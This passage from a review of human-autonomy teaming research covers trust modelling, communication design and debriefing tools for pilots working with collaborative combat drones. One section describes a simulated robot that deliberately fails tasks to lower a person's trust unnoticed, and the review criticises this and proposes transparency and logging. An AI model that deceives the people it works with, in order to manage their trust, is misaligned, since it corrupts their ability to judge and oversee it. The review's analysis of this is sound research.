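where r is the share of tasks that succeed, s is the amount a success adds and f is the amount a failure adds. If the software keeps succeeding five times out of six, trust settles at about 0.56, which is still too low for this pilot to delegate. To keep trust above 0.65 in the long run, the software would have to succeed about 88% of the time.

A pilot who reacts this strongly to failure may be reasonable. If a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, the rule for accepting advice requires an 80% success rate. At that rate, the formula gives a trust of exactly 0.5, so this pilot's threshold of 0.65 is somewhat more cautious than the rule requires.

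The loop does more damage when good software happens to fail early. With these numbers, the pilot keeps using it after a first failure only if at least seven successes came before. Software that succeeds 95% of the time has a 30% chance of failing at least once in its first seven tasks. About three pilots in ten would therefore stop using it within those seven tasks, even though their trust would have settled at 0.83 if they had continued.

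Designers can break the loop by giving the pilot evidence that doesn't depend on delegating the same task again. The CCA could do a less risky task, or, after the pilot has done the job, the tablet could show what the software would have done. It could also show how the same software performed for other pilots, which would suit CCAs because dozens of people may deal with one in a day. *TIP* (2023) extends trust modelling to teams of several people and several robots, where people also learn about a robot through their teammates. Second-hand successes may well raise trust less than those the pilot has seen, so a designer would need to measure how much they add to a.

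Guo and Yang's model predicts trust ratings but not the decision to delegate, so it does not include the threshold of 0.65. Real pilots may not have a fixed threshold, since trust scores did not predict the Army aviators' use of automation. To predict use, a designer would have to fit the threshold to records of when pilots delegated, probably separately for each task.

### Time-series models

Lee and Moray published an influential mathematical model of trust in automation in 1992. Their experiments used a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose operators could control it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. A simplified version of the model is

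Trust now = φ × previous trust + A × performance − B × fault + noise

Here φ, A and B are numbers that the modeller estimates from people's ratings. If φ is 0.8, a fault that cuts trust by 0.20 still leaves it 0.16 lower one task later and about 0.13 lower two tasks later. This matches Lee's finding in his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that a fault affected trust for several trials. Lee also found that operators' use of the automatic controllers corresponded to trust combined with self-confidence.

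The equation includes only one previous step. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) explains that Lee and Moray chose this because adding earlier steps did not improve the fit to their data. Raeth and Reising, who worked for the US Air Force, adapted the model for a fighter pilot attacking a ground target. They added the danger of the situation, let faults take any size from 0 to 100%, and replaced the single previous step with a weighted average of the last several. The weights differ between experienced and inexperienced pilots.

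These additions are plausible, since a pilot crossing enemy lines probably reacts to a fault differently from someone running a dairy. But Raeth and Reising based the longer memory on their reading of the research, and hoped that a cockpit demonstration would lead to more data. They also treated all faults as equally significant in their demonstration, whether the software planned a poor route or a circuit breaker disabled a sensor. A pilot might forgive the sensor fault much sooner, because it is little evidence of how well the software makes decisions.

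### Estimating hidden trust from behaviour

A time-series model needs frequent trust ratings to fit its equation. OPTIMo (the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), which Xu and Dudek introduced in 2015, also learns from what people do. It treats trust as a hidden variable and calculates how likely each level of trust is. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists the four kinds of data OPTIMo uses: whether the robot succeeded, whether the person intervened, whether the person reported a rise or fall in trust, and a trust rating between 0 and 1.

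After each event, a model like this makes two updates. It first shifts its estimate of trust according to how the robot performed. It then uses Bayes' rule to check the estimate against the person's behaviour:

New probability of a trust level ∝ old probability × chance of this behaviour at that level

Suppose the software's model starts with equal probabilities of high and low trust. In the model, pilots override a CCA 60% of the time when their trust is low and 10% of the time when it is high. If the pilot overrides the CCA, the probability of low trust rises from 50% to 86%. But if a new threat has made the CCA's orders obsolete, nearly all pilots would override it, perhaps 90% of those with low trust and 80% of those with high trust. The same action then raises the probability of low trust only to 53%. A model that omits the threat would therefore greatly overestimate the probability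 that the pilot's trust is low.

*Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) combines the time-series model with OPTIMo's method and takes account of how well the person and the robot perform together.

### How well the models predict trust

Guo and Yang compared the three models on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while checking images for threats. The drones' threat alerts were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after every one. Each model used the ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth rating after that to predict the rest.

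On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.072 for the Beta model, 0.101 for the time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. However, Guo and Yang had adapted the other two models to use only the drones' record of successes and failures, so OPTIMo lacked data on people's interventions, which are a large part of its design. The comparison supports using the Beta model in software that has a record of its own performance but no data on what the pilot is doing. It doesn't show which model would do best with a full cockpit log.

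The Beta model was also more accurate when people rated their trust more often. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Extending the initial period of constant rating from ten trials to 40 helped less, reducing the error from 0.072 to 0.068. Occasionally asking pilots about their trust during a mission therefore seems more useful than a long training session, but it adds to their workload.

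Some people did not fit the model at all. Guo and Yang describe "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low however the drones performed. Four of the 39 people reported very low trust almost throughout. Sixteen more successes wouldn't raise such a pilot's trust, and software that kept trying to raise it would waste the pilot's time.

The Beta model also assumes that the software's ability never changes and that the pilot learns the result of each task immediately. Because the totals keep growing, each new experience matters less than the last. Suppose the pilot in the worked example has seen 190 successes and 10 failures, which puts trust at 0.82. If an update then made the software fail half the time, trust would take about 36 more tasks to fall to 0.65. A real pilot would surely notice sooner, so designers should reduce the weight of old experience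 when the software changes.

A CCA's task may also last several minutes, and a pilot could lose confidence long before it ends. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates a Beta model at every step of a task. It measures performance with a continuous score, derived by optimisation so that designers don't have to write one by hand.

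### Different equations for good and bad performance

An ordinary linear model has trust respond as strongly to good news as to bad. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, avoid this by switching between two equations of the same form:

Next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G

One set of values for A, B and G applies when the system performs worse than expected, and another when it performs as expected or better. Four further sets keep trust between 0% and 100%.

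The data for the model came from 51 people who supervised a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors. They could widen the formation to search faster or narrow it to detect people more reliably, and they did subtraction problems in their spare moments. Participants adjusted their reported trust in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without reporting it. Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on the second. Looking two steps back instead of one made almost no difference to the predictions, which agrees with Lee and Moray's choice of one.

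The researchers sorted people into three types: ambivalent (59%), pessimistic (33%) and optimistic (8%). Pessimists lose trust quickly and gain it slowly, and optimists do the opposite. If this holds for pilots, the software could work out a new pilot's type from a short session instead of learning a separate model for each pilot.

There is little evidence for the types. The percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so the optimistic type seems to be based on four participants. For the pessimists, the fitted value of B is negative in both equations, which means better performance lowers their trust. Few people can have reacted that way. It seems more likely that the performance score, which depended on how fast the swarm had recently found survivors, didn't measure what these participants were paying attention to.

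Williams and colleagues also report that the models for each type had a lower maximum error than a single model for everyone. This is partly because the worst error among four people is usually smaller than the worst among about 50. Comparing average errors for the same people under both models would be fairer.

### Software that plans around the pilot's trust

The models described so far estimate trust but aren't used to choose actions in response to it. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) uses a POMDP in which the hidden part is a person's trust in a robot. The robot and the person clear a table together, and the person can step in and pick up any object the robot reaches for.

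The robot needs two models of the person. The first predicts how each outcome changes trust:

Next trust = α × current trust + β + noise

There are separate values of α and β for each outcome, such as moving a bottle successfully or dropping a glass. The second predicts whether the person will let the robot act:

Chance of letting it act = S(p × gain from success − (1 − p) × loss from failure)

In this formula, p is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which rises with trust, and S converts any number into a probability. Moving the wine glass gains 3 points and breaking it loses 9. If the person thinks the robot has a 70% chance of success, the probability that they let it move the glass is 35%. If they think it has a 90% chance, the probability is 86%. For a plastic bottle, which gains 1 point and loses nothing if the robot drops it, the same change raises the probability only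 from 67% to 71%. The robot can therefore build trust by moving bottles, which people let it move anyway, before it attempts the glass.

Chen and colleagues learned these models from 222 people online. They then compared the planning robot with one that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first. Both robots always succeeded. In an online test with 201 new participants, people intervened on the glass 31% less often with the planning robot. In a test with 20 people and a real robot, the reduction was 71%. Teams with the planning robot also scored significantly more points.

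The result shows that the order of tasks matters, but it is weaker evidence that modelling trust helps. The behaviour model with trust fitted people's choices only slightly better than the version without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4). It also has at least three more adjustable parameters, and a standard penalty for these would leave the two versions about level. A designer could get much of the benefit from a simple rule that a CCA should do easy tasks first.

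The models need very different amounts of data:

| Model | Data needed to build it | Data needed during a mission |
|---|---|---|
| Time series | Trust ratings after many successive tasks, with records of performance and faults | Performance and faults |
| OPTIMo | Successes, interventions and some trust ratings from each person | Successes and interventions, plus ratings when available |
| Beta | Trust ratings from earlier users, and a short series from the new one | Successes and failures, plus an occasional rating |
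| Switched linear | Frequent trust reports and a continuous performance score | The performance score and the person's type |
| POMDP | Trust ratings and interventions for every kind of task and outcome, plus a value for each outcome | Outcomes and interventions |

For an early CCA simulation, the Beta model is a sensible starting point because designers can see why trust goes up or down. A POMDP would be much harder to build for air combat because a battle has far more combinations than pilots could rate, whereas Chen and colleagues had five objects with three outcomes each.

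### Whether distrust spreads between drones

A pilot with four CCAs needs four estimates of trust, and a failure by one aircraft may affect trust in the other three. Mator and Piper describe two rival theories in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. In component-specific trust, people judge each machine on its own record. In system-wide trust, one machine's errors lower trust in all of them. Keller and Rice found evidence of system-wide trust in 2009, when errors by unreliable aids reduced people's trust in reliable ones.

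How much one CCA's failure lowers trust in the others could decide whether the pilot uses any of them. Suppose the pilot's trust in each of the four CCAs is 0.80 in the Beta model, and one fails. If the pilot judges them separately, trust in the other three stays at 0.80. If half the failure counts against the others, trust in them falls to 0.71 and the pilot still uses them. If all of it counts, trust in every CCA falls to 0.63 and the pilot stops delegating to any of them.

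In the experiment where fighter pilots told reliable drones from unreliable ones, a faulty CCA did not significantly lower trust in the others, which fits component-specific trust. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory, Mator and colleagues had thirteen experienced pilots fly six scenarios with four CCAs in an immersive cockpit simulator. In four of the scenarios, one CCA lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose a CCA to strike a ground target. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that giving the aircraft different names and suggested capabilities made no clear difference to trust. Pilots found the faulty CCA more mentally demanding than the reliable ones.

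It is encouraging that distrust did not spread, but the task made it easy to blame only the CCA at fault. According to Mator and Piper's slides, pilots had 20 seconds to report an error before an air battle manager told them about it over the headset. The pilots therefore knew that something had gone wrong, and the fault was visible, brief and fairly harmless. In combat, a pilot may know only that a missile missed, not which CCA supplied the bad data. Lyons also cautioned that this was one study with a small sample. A study of thirteen pilots could easily miss a modest effect.

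An average can also hide opposite reactions. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes a study that looked at whether people's trust in two agents moved together, stayed separate or moved apart when they judged one in the presence of the other. If, after one CCA fails, one pilot trusts the others less and another pilot trusts them more by comparison, the average might not change. Researchers should therefore report results for each pilot as well as the mean.

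Designers shouldn't always try to stop a pilot's distrust of one CCA from spreading to the others. If a fault in the shared software makes one CCA mistake a decoy for a fighter, the pilot should also trust the other three less to tell decoys from fighters. But if one CCA lags because of a damaged engine, the pilot has no reason to doubt the rest. After a failure, the most useful thing to tell the pilot would be whether the cause is specific to one aircraft or shared.

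### A simulation in which trust stayed high

Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulates whole teams of people and robots. The simulated people's trust follows rules that Kalluri wrote and adjusted to match published research. In one scenario, five simulated people worked with five unreliable robots. The team succeeded in 33% of its tasks, yet average trust was 73 out of 100, the highest of five scenarios. In another scenario, the robots were far more reliable and the team succeeded in 64% of its tasks, but average trust was 38.

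Kalluri interprets this as a sign that trust can diverge from performance, and warns that continued work with unreliable robots may inflate trust. The starting values explain much of the pattern. Trust began at 70 with unreliable robots and rose by 3 points, while with reliable robots it began at 20 and rose by 18. A fair comparison would start both teams at the same level of trust.

It is still odd that trust rose when two thirds of the tasks failed. Kalluri set each failure to have 1.5 times the effect of a success, so task results alone should have lowered trust about three times as much as they raised it. Instead, the losses were only about half the gains. Other rules in the simulation must have been adding trust. The robots' regular messages to their human teammates are a likely source, since more frequent communication raised trust in Kalluri's other tests. With the weights from the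 worked example, the Beta model predicts that trust in software with a 33% success rate would settle at 0.11.

Kalluri checked the simulation against a review of earlier experiments. Four of the eight factors had an effect on trust within the range the review reported, and the ranking of the factors was similar. This supports using the simulation to explore which factors might matter. The simulation can't show that pilots would keep trusting a CCA that fails two times in three, but designers could test this with a simple experiment. Pilots could use an unreliable CCA with and without frequent, friendly status messages, to see whether the messages alone maintain trust.

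### Repairing trust or keeping it sufficient

After a failure, a designer could try to restore the pilot's trust with an apology, an explanation or a promise to do better, but this may work only a limited number of times. Kalluri cites research by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the usual strategies fully restored people's view of a robot after it had violated their trust three times.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that repairing trust is only part of the problem. Trust can become too low without any failure, for instance when the mission becomes more dangerous and requires more trust. They propose "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task. The team can raise trust, lower it if the robot is becoming a poor match for the task, or reduce the trust the task requires by giving people more control.

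In the worked example, full repair would mean raising trust from 0.63 back to 0.80, which takes 16 successes. Satisficing would take only two, enough to pass 0.65. It might take none if the CCA proposed each action and waited for the pilot's approval, because the pilot would risk less by using it. The pilot would then also start getting evidence about the CCA again.

The argument for repairing trust more fully is that a pilot with barely enough trust to delegate will stop after one more failure. If the pilot resumes delegating at 0.67 and the CCA fails again, trust drops to 0.56 and the pilot stops. If trust has reached 0.80, which takes 16 successes, another failure lowers it only to 0.72, still above 0.67. Repeatedly handing tasks back and forth in a battle would be tiring and possibly dangerous, so a team that expects occasional failures needs more than the minimum trust required to delegate.

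However, the pilot's reduced trust may be correct, in which case an apology that restores it to 0.80 without any change to the software would cause over-reliance. Satisficing lets the team respond to low trust by changing the task instead of trying to change the pilot's mind. The main difficulty is deciding how much trust each task requires and then measuring it during the mission. Webb and Hunt suggest indirect measures such as gaze, or how closely the movements of people and robots match, but neither has been shown to measure a fighter pilot's trust well enough for software to act on it. The level of control is easier to manage, since designers can agree before a flight which tasks need the pilot's approval after a failure.

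### When managing trust becomes manipulation

Several of these researchers want software to influence trust as well as estimate it. Guo and Yang suggest that a robot could use recovery strategies when it detects an unexpected drop in trust. Williams and colleagues hope to guide a supervisor's trust towards an appropriate level. However, software that chooses its actions for their effect on the pilot's trust may end up manipulating the pilot.

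In a simulation with no real participants, Chen and colleagues gave their robot a 90% chance of dropping the wine glass, so the team would do better if the simulated person took it. They also allowed the robot to fail on purpose, and reduced the points for moving a bottle. The robot began by reaching for a can to see whether the person would intervene. If the person didn't, the robot inferred that trust was too high, deliberately dropped the bottles, and only then reached for the glass. Over 10,000 runs, this plan lost an average of 1.36 points, while a plan designed to maximise trust lost 1.65.

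The argument for the plan is that it aims to raise the team's score, which the person shares, and corrects dangerous over-trust. It also does better than a robot that simply tries to be trusted. This matters for CCAs because vendors are paid partly on operators' feedback and could be tempted to maximise trust.

But the plan works only while the person doesn't know about it. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them. Once pilots learn that a CCA sometimes fails deliberately, they can no longer judge what it can do from its failures, or from a run of easy successes that the software has arranged to win them over. The second step of the loop then stops giving them reliable evidence, so experience can't calibrate their trust. The trust model would also become unreliable, because the people whose data went into it took the robot's behaviour at face value.

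Deliberate failure is also unnecessary when the software can communicate. Chen and colleagues used it partly because their robot arm couldn't speak. A CCA can warn the pilot that it has probably misidentified a target, which lowers the pilot's trust in its target identification without wasting a missile or damaging trust in its flying.

Designers could allow only methods of influencing a pilot's trust that would still work if the pilot knew exactly what the software was doing and why. Accurate confidence figures meet this standard, and so does starting with easier tasks if the pilot knows that the harder ones are untested. Deliberate mistakes, hidden errors and confidence figures adjusted to suit the pilot's mood would all fail it. Testers can enforce the rule by logging each time an estimate of the pilot's trust changed what the software did, and showing the pilot the log in the debrief.

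## Specifying and measuring communication between pilot and aircraft

When a CCA has probably misidentified a target, a warning can correct the pilot's trust only if it arrives while the pilot can still act on it. Designers have to decide which messages the pilot and the aircraft exchange, when to send each one and how the sender will know it got through. They can work this out from the tasks the two share, then test the exchange in a simulator.

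### From shared tasks to messages

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a method called interdependence analysis. The designer splits a job into subtasks and lists what each one requires, such as a skill, a sensor or a piece of knowledge. The designer then rates how well one team member could do each subtask and how much another could help.

Colours make the ratings easy to scan. For the member doing the work, green means it can do the work alone, yellow means it isn't fully reliable, orange means it has some ability but not enough, and red means it has none. For the helper, green means its help would make the work more efficient, yellow means its help would make the result more reliable, orange means the work can't succeed without its help, and red means it can't help.

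The designer chooses which kinds of help to support, then works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other for each kind. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, so the aim is to provide enough of each ability rather than as much as possible.

Suppose an enemy radar switches on, and the F-22 pilot sends one of the forward CCAs to investigate. The CCA finds two vehicles that could be the radar, and then its data link drops. The analysis might look like this:

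| Subtask | The CCA's software | Help from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to the area | Green: can do it alone | Green: may know a quicker route |
| Find vehicles that could be the radar | Yellow: may miss one | Yellow: can pass on reports from other aircraft |
| Decide which vehicle is the radar | Yellow: sometimes wrong | Yellow: can compare both with other evidence |
| Carry on without a link | Green: can do it alone | Red: can't help |

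The pilot and the CCA have to communicate to choose between the two vehicles. The pilot has to observe both vehicles, predict what the CCA will do if no answer comes, and direct it to one of them. The software can carry on alone if the link is lost, but the pilot then can't observe or direct the CCA, and can predict its actions only from what the software showed beforehand. The software should therefore include its lost-link plan in its reply to the original order.

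The designer can now write down the messages. The times here are only examples, which simulator tests would have to adjust:

| Moment | Message | Timing | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot gives the order | The area to search, how close the CCA may go and what it should do if the link drops | When the pilot chooses | The tablet shows how the software interpreted the order, and the pilot confirms |
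| The CCA finds two candidates | Both positions, the confidence in each, the default choice and the deadline for an answer | Within 2 seconds, or later if the pilot is evading a missile and the deadline allows | The pilot picks one, and the software sends the choice back |
| The link drops | None can get through, so the tablet shows the CCA's predicted position and the time since last contact | After 5 seconds of silence | None possible |
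| The link returns | What the CCA found and did, and the number of the last order it received | Before any other data | The pilot confirms the order or replaces it |

The default and the deadline follow the design of an earlier robot that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues use as an example. The robot sent its operator a picture of an obstacle with a yes-or-no question about whether it could drive through, and decided for itself if the operator took too long to answer.

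The most awkward case is when the link drops just after the pilot picks the northern vehicle. Without a reply, the pilot can't tell whether the CCA received the choice. More acknowledgements can't remove this uncertainty, because the last message can always be lost, but designers can make it harmless. Giving every order a number and an expiry time prevents an old choice from taking effect late. The lost-link plan should also be safe whether or not the choice arrived. For example, the CCA could watch both vehicles from a distance until the link returns, while the pilot plans as if either might be the radar.

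An announced plan helps the pilot only if the software keeps to it. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), an agent spoke its next action aloud but chose its actions moment by moment, without a model of its human partner. Participants wanted announcements they could treat as commitments, and explanations that responded to what they were doing. A CCA that has announced a move to the northern vehicle should therefore complete the move or tell the pilot that the plan has changed.

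Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues used their method in a DARPA contest in which people remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. They first used a recorded script to automate part of a task, picking up a hose. The script often failed because the robot couldn't check its grip and the operator had no chance to do so. Showing the operator each step in advance wasn't enough, since any failure still meant abandoning the script. The system became reliable once the operator could also change, repeat or skip steps. In the five contest runs with the hose, half of the 50 scripts needed intervention and eight failed, but the operator recovered from all eight failures.

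The team came first out of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The score is weak evidence for the method, because a contest can't separate the method's effect from that of the team's engineering skill. The history of the script is more useful to a CCA designer, because the robot's ability stayed much the same while the operator's ability to observe and direct it improved.

### Playbooks

A playbook is a set of plans that the pilot and the software share in advance, and the pilot calls up a plan with a short command. To investigate the radar, the pilot could tap "Investigate" and mark an area. The play would already specify how close to fly, which sensors to use, and what to do if there are two candidates or no link. Plays can take much less time than detailed steering, as Andrews assumed. They also make the software easier to predict, because pilots can practise each play before they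 need it.

*Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming* (Tokadlı and Dorneich, 2023) draws on prototype interfaces for delegating tasks in single-pilot airliners and long-distance space flight. It combines the results with other research into a list of requirements for software that works in a team. Tokadlı and Dorneich note that the requirements still need validation, so the list is a useful checklist but doesn't show that plays improve performance.

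A play covers only the situations that its designers foresaw. If "Investigate" is designed for a single radar, the pilot may have to abandon the play as soon as a second candidate appears. In the robot contest, the operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, but three of the five hose runs would have failed without the older control for individual joints. CCA designers should likewise keep basic orders, such as a heading or a command to hold position, even if pilots rarely use them.

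### Tablet, voice and automatic messages

A tablet suits orders that involve a place or a choice between several options, and it keeps the message on screen. But it takes the pilot's eyes and a hand away from flying. *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) describes the use of a tablet in a demonstration at Edwards Air Force Base, with a data link that worked beyond line of sight.

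Voice leaves the eyes and hands free, but it competes with the radio, and a listener can miss or mishear it. Automatic messages take no effort from the pilot to send and suit routine facts such as position and fuel. The pilot still has to read them, so a CCA that reports everything would add to the data overload that worries Cropsey.

In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) compared voice with typed messages in 20 three-person crews that operated a simulated reconnaissance drone. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the drone and a photographer took pictures of targets. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message. The researchers counted the delay for voice as zero, which assumes that listeners took in every message immediately. Crews using voice scored higher in every mission, but the difference was not statistically significant.

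The 10.5 seconds didn't include typing, so a message from a CCA could wait just as long on a tablet. For the two vehicles, a sensible compromise would be to show the options on the tablet and play a short spoken alert, such as "two candidates", so the pilot knows to look.

### Measuring how a team communicates

A simulator can log every message, and testers can calculate several measures from the log.

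The **anticipation ratio** is the number of times team members offer information divided by the number of times they request it. If a CCA offers 12 facts and the pilot requests 4, the ratio is 3. A high ratio suggests that team members know what the others need. But another 20 pointless fuel updates would raise the ratio to 8, so testers should count only information that the pilot needed at the time.

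**Response delay** is the time from a message to the reply or action it requires. Testers should measure how long the pilot takes to notice the message separately from how long the pilot takes to decide, because a louder alert can shorten only the first.

In **closed-loop acknowledgement**, the receiver sends back what it understood, and the sender confirms or corrects it. Testers can calculate the share of orders that complete this loop. But pilots may confirm out of habit, so testers should sometimes send back wrong interpretations and count how many the pilot corrects.

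**Coordination score.** Cooke and colleagues calculate this from the times of three events at each target. The navigator gives information about the target (I), the pilot and photographer negotiate height and speed (N), and the photographer reports a good picture (F):

κ = (time from I to F) / (time from N to F)

In the radar example, the CCA might report two candidates at 0 seconds, settle the choice with the pilot at 20 seconds and report a firm identification at 50 seconds. The score is 50/30, or about 1.7. If every step took twice as long, the score would be 100/60, which is the same. The score therefore measures the pattern of an exchange and doesn't show whether the whole exchange is too slow.

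**Stability of coordination.** Testers can use the Hurst exponent to measure how much a team's coordination pattern persists from one target to the next. A value of 0.5 means earlier scores don't predict later ones, and a value near 1 means the pattern lasts. Crews using text averaged 0.95 and crews using voice 0.90, a statistically significant difference. The more stable crews did not perform better. A team can keep repeating a poor routine, and a team that has just lost its data link may need to change its routine quickly.

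### A software pilot in a crew of three

Cooke and colleagues later replaced the human pilot in this task with an ACT-R agent, which flew the drone and read and wrote text messages. The agent had about 2,400 production rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. The experiment compared 30 crews. Ten had the agent, ten had an inexperienced human pilot, and ten had an experimenter who offered and requested information at the right times. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

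| Average result | Software pilot | Inexperienced human | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score, from a maximum of 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, from a maximum of 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Quality of teamwork, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The first two team scores did not differ significantly, but with ten crews in each group, this doesn't show that the agent was as good as a novice. Crews with the agent were significantly less efficient at each target. In four missions, the agent stopped responding because of technical faults, so the researchers estimated the missing scores.

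The agent scored 889 in 120 earlier test runs with simple software partners, better than the human average, but its score fell to 608 with people. CCA developers could similarly overestimate how well their messages work if they test them only against a simulated pilot who always replies promptly and in the expected words.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the agent requested information more than they offered it, but their counts suggest that these crews communicated less overall. In the first mission, crews with the agent made 5.5 inquiries about each other's status, compared with 14.2 in crews with a novice pilot and 17.9 in crews with the expert. By the last mission, the other crews had cut their inquiries to 7.4 and 12.7, while crews with the agent still made 5.8. This may be because the agent couldn't understand ordinary messages well enough, so people had to use a template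 to write to it.

The expert's crews did better on nearly every measure, including responses to surprises such as a new target. This fits the idea that one member who shares information at the right time can improve a whole team. But the expert was also a more skilled pilot than the novices, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from communication.

### Training people to work with a software pilot

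In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested whether better communication would last after a brief training session. They again used 30 crews of three, each with two participants and a pilot. Participants believed the pilot was software, but it was a researcher following a script.

Each crew received one of three types of training, all of which consisted of a 30-minute slideshow and a 40-minute practice mission. In coordination training, the pilot sent or requested important information after 20 seconds instead of 60, to set an example for the others. In trust-calibration training, participants learned that the software was still in development and made mistakes, and they practised repeating messages when it didn't respond. Control training covered only the basic tasks.

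The crews then flew five missions. From the second mission on, the researchers introduced two main kinds of failure. Some were equipment failures, in which a screen or communication channel stopped working. Others were errors by the supposed software, in which the pilot misunderstood messages or flew towards an enemy position while reporting that all was well.

| Measure | Coordination training | Trust-calibration training |
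|---|---|---|
| Anticipation ratio | Higher than in both other groups | No improvement over control |
| Efficiency at each target | Better than control | No significant improvement |
| Recovery from the pilot's errors | Better than control | No significant improvement |
| Recovery from equipment failures | No improvement | No improvement |
| Trust after the last mission, from one question | No significant difference from control | Higher than in both other groups |
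| Trust from a longer questionnaire | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures, but it helped with the pilot's errors instead. They suggest that equipment failures required people to get information by new routes, such as asking the navigator for a figure that normally appeared on the photographer's screen. The training had only made the usual exchanges faster. Pilots who will work with CCAs probably need to practise with broken links and missing data as well as with an aircraft that is working normally.

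The result for target efficiency is less certain than it appears, because the analysis seems to treat pictures of different targets as independent, with 934 degrees of freedom, although they came from only 30 crews. The p-value was 0.041, so a comparison of whole crews might not have found a significant difference. The evidence for the anticipation ratio is stronger, although its statistics correspond to 33 crews, not 30.

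Higher trust after calibration training isn't evidence of better-calibrated trust. All three groups faced the same failures, and the questionnaires didn't measure whether people's trust matched the pilot's reliability. Participants also had no other way to fly the drone, so they couldn't show calibration by choosing when to rely on the pilot. A better test would let participants take over the flying and would measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

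### Debriefing as a slower channel

A pilot in combat has no time to ask why a CCA chose the southern vehicle, but can ask after landing and use the answer to correct their mental model before the next flight. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing a tool for this called ARCADE (Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine). It combines pre-mission information with flight data, and pilots can question it as if the CCA's pilot were in the room. The laboratory has delivered a prototype to Jensen's Experimental Operations Unit for testing.

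ARCADE grew out of a research project called SMMAAL (Shared Mental Model Alignment via After-Action Explanations). *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version for people who build a house with an AI agent in the game Minecraft. This version plays video from the person's and the agent's points of view side by side and marks the moments when the agent made a decision. A language model answers questions using a written description of the agent and a log of events. If the agent kept chopping after the person had enough wood, the person could ask which phase of its plan the agent was in.

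Military debriefs usually sort errors into perception, decision and execution. If the CCA went to the southern vehicle because it misread an image, it would need better target recognition. If it followed its default because no answer arrived, it might need a longer deadline. If it flew to the wrong place, the flight software would need correcting.

The main risk is a convincing answer that is wrong. The laboratory says hallucination, in which a language model invents facts, is a problem for ARCADE, as is commercial models' poor grasp of pilots' language. Gu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which language models explained robots' behaviour clearly but not always accurately. One of the agents in their own tool follows a decision tree, and the log records which branch it took, so a pilot can check an answer against the log. If a log contains only positions and actions, the language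 model's explanation of an action is a guess. CCA software should therefore record the options it considered, its confidence in each, the last order it received and the rule or estimate that determined its choice.

Gu and colleagues proposed an experiment but had not yet run it. People would build three houses, with or without the tool between attempts. The researchers would introduce errors into the agent's perception, decisions or actions and test whether people could identify the cause. The Air Force could test ARCADE the same way, by giving pilots simulated missions with known faults and comparing the diagnoses of pilots who used ARCADE with those of pilots who had only the raw data.

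A misunderstanding can also do harm before the debrief. *Are you with me?* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz) proposes a way to detect mismatched mental models from what team members say during a task. For example, if the pilot refers to "the radar" after the CCA has reported two possible radars, the software could ask which one the pilot means.

### Teammate or tool?

Researchers disagree about whether to call such software a teammate. Supporters of the term argue that it directs designers' attention to the interaction between the pilot and the software. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that dividing up tasks alone misses how people and machines depend on each other. Tokadlı and Dorneich found that people preferred an autonomous teammate with human-like qualities, such as the ability to hold a conversation.

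The strongest reason to avoid the word is that software can't answer for a bad decision the way a human wingman can. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, pointed out that a pilot can delegate authority to software but remains legally responsible for the flight. The word may also raise expectations too high. Tokadlı and Dorneich say that current systems are not yet sophisticated enough to be true teammates, and that trust falls when software with a human-like appearance or manner doesn't meet people's expectations.

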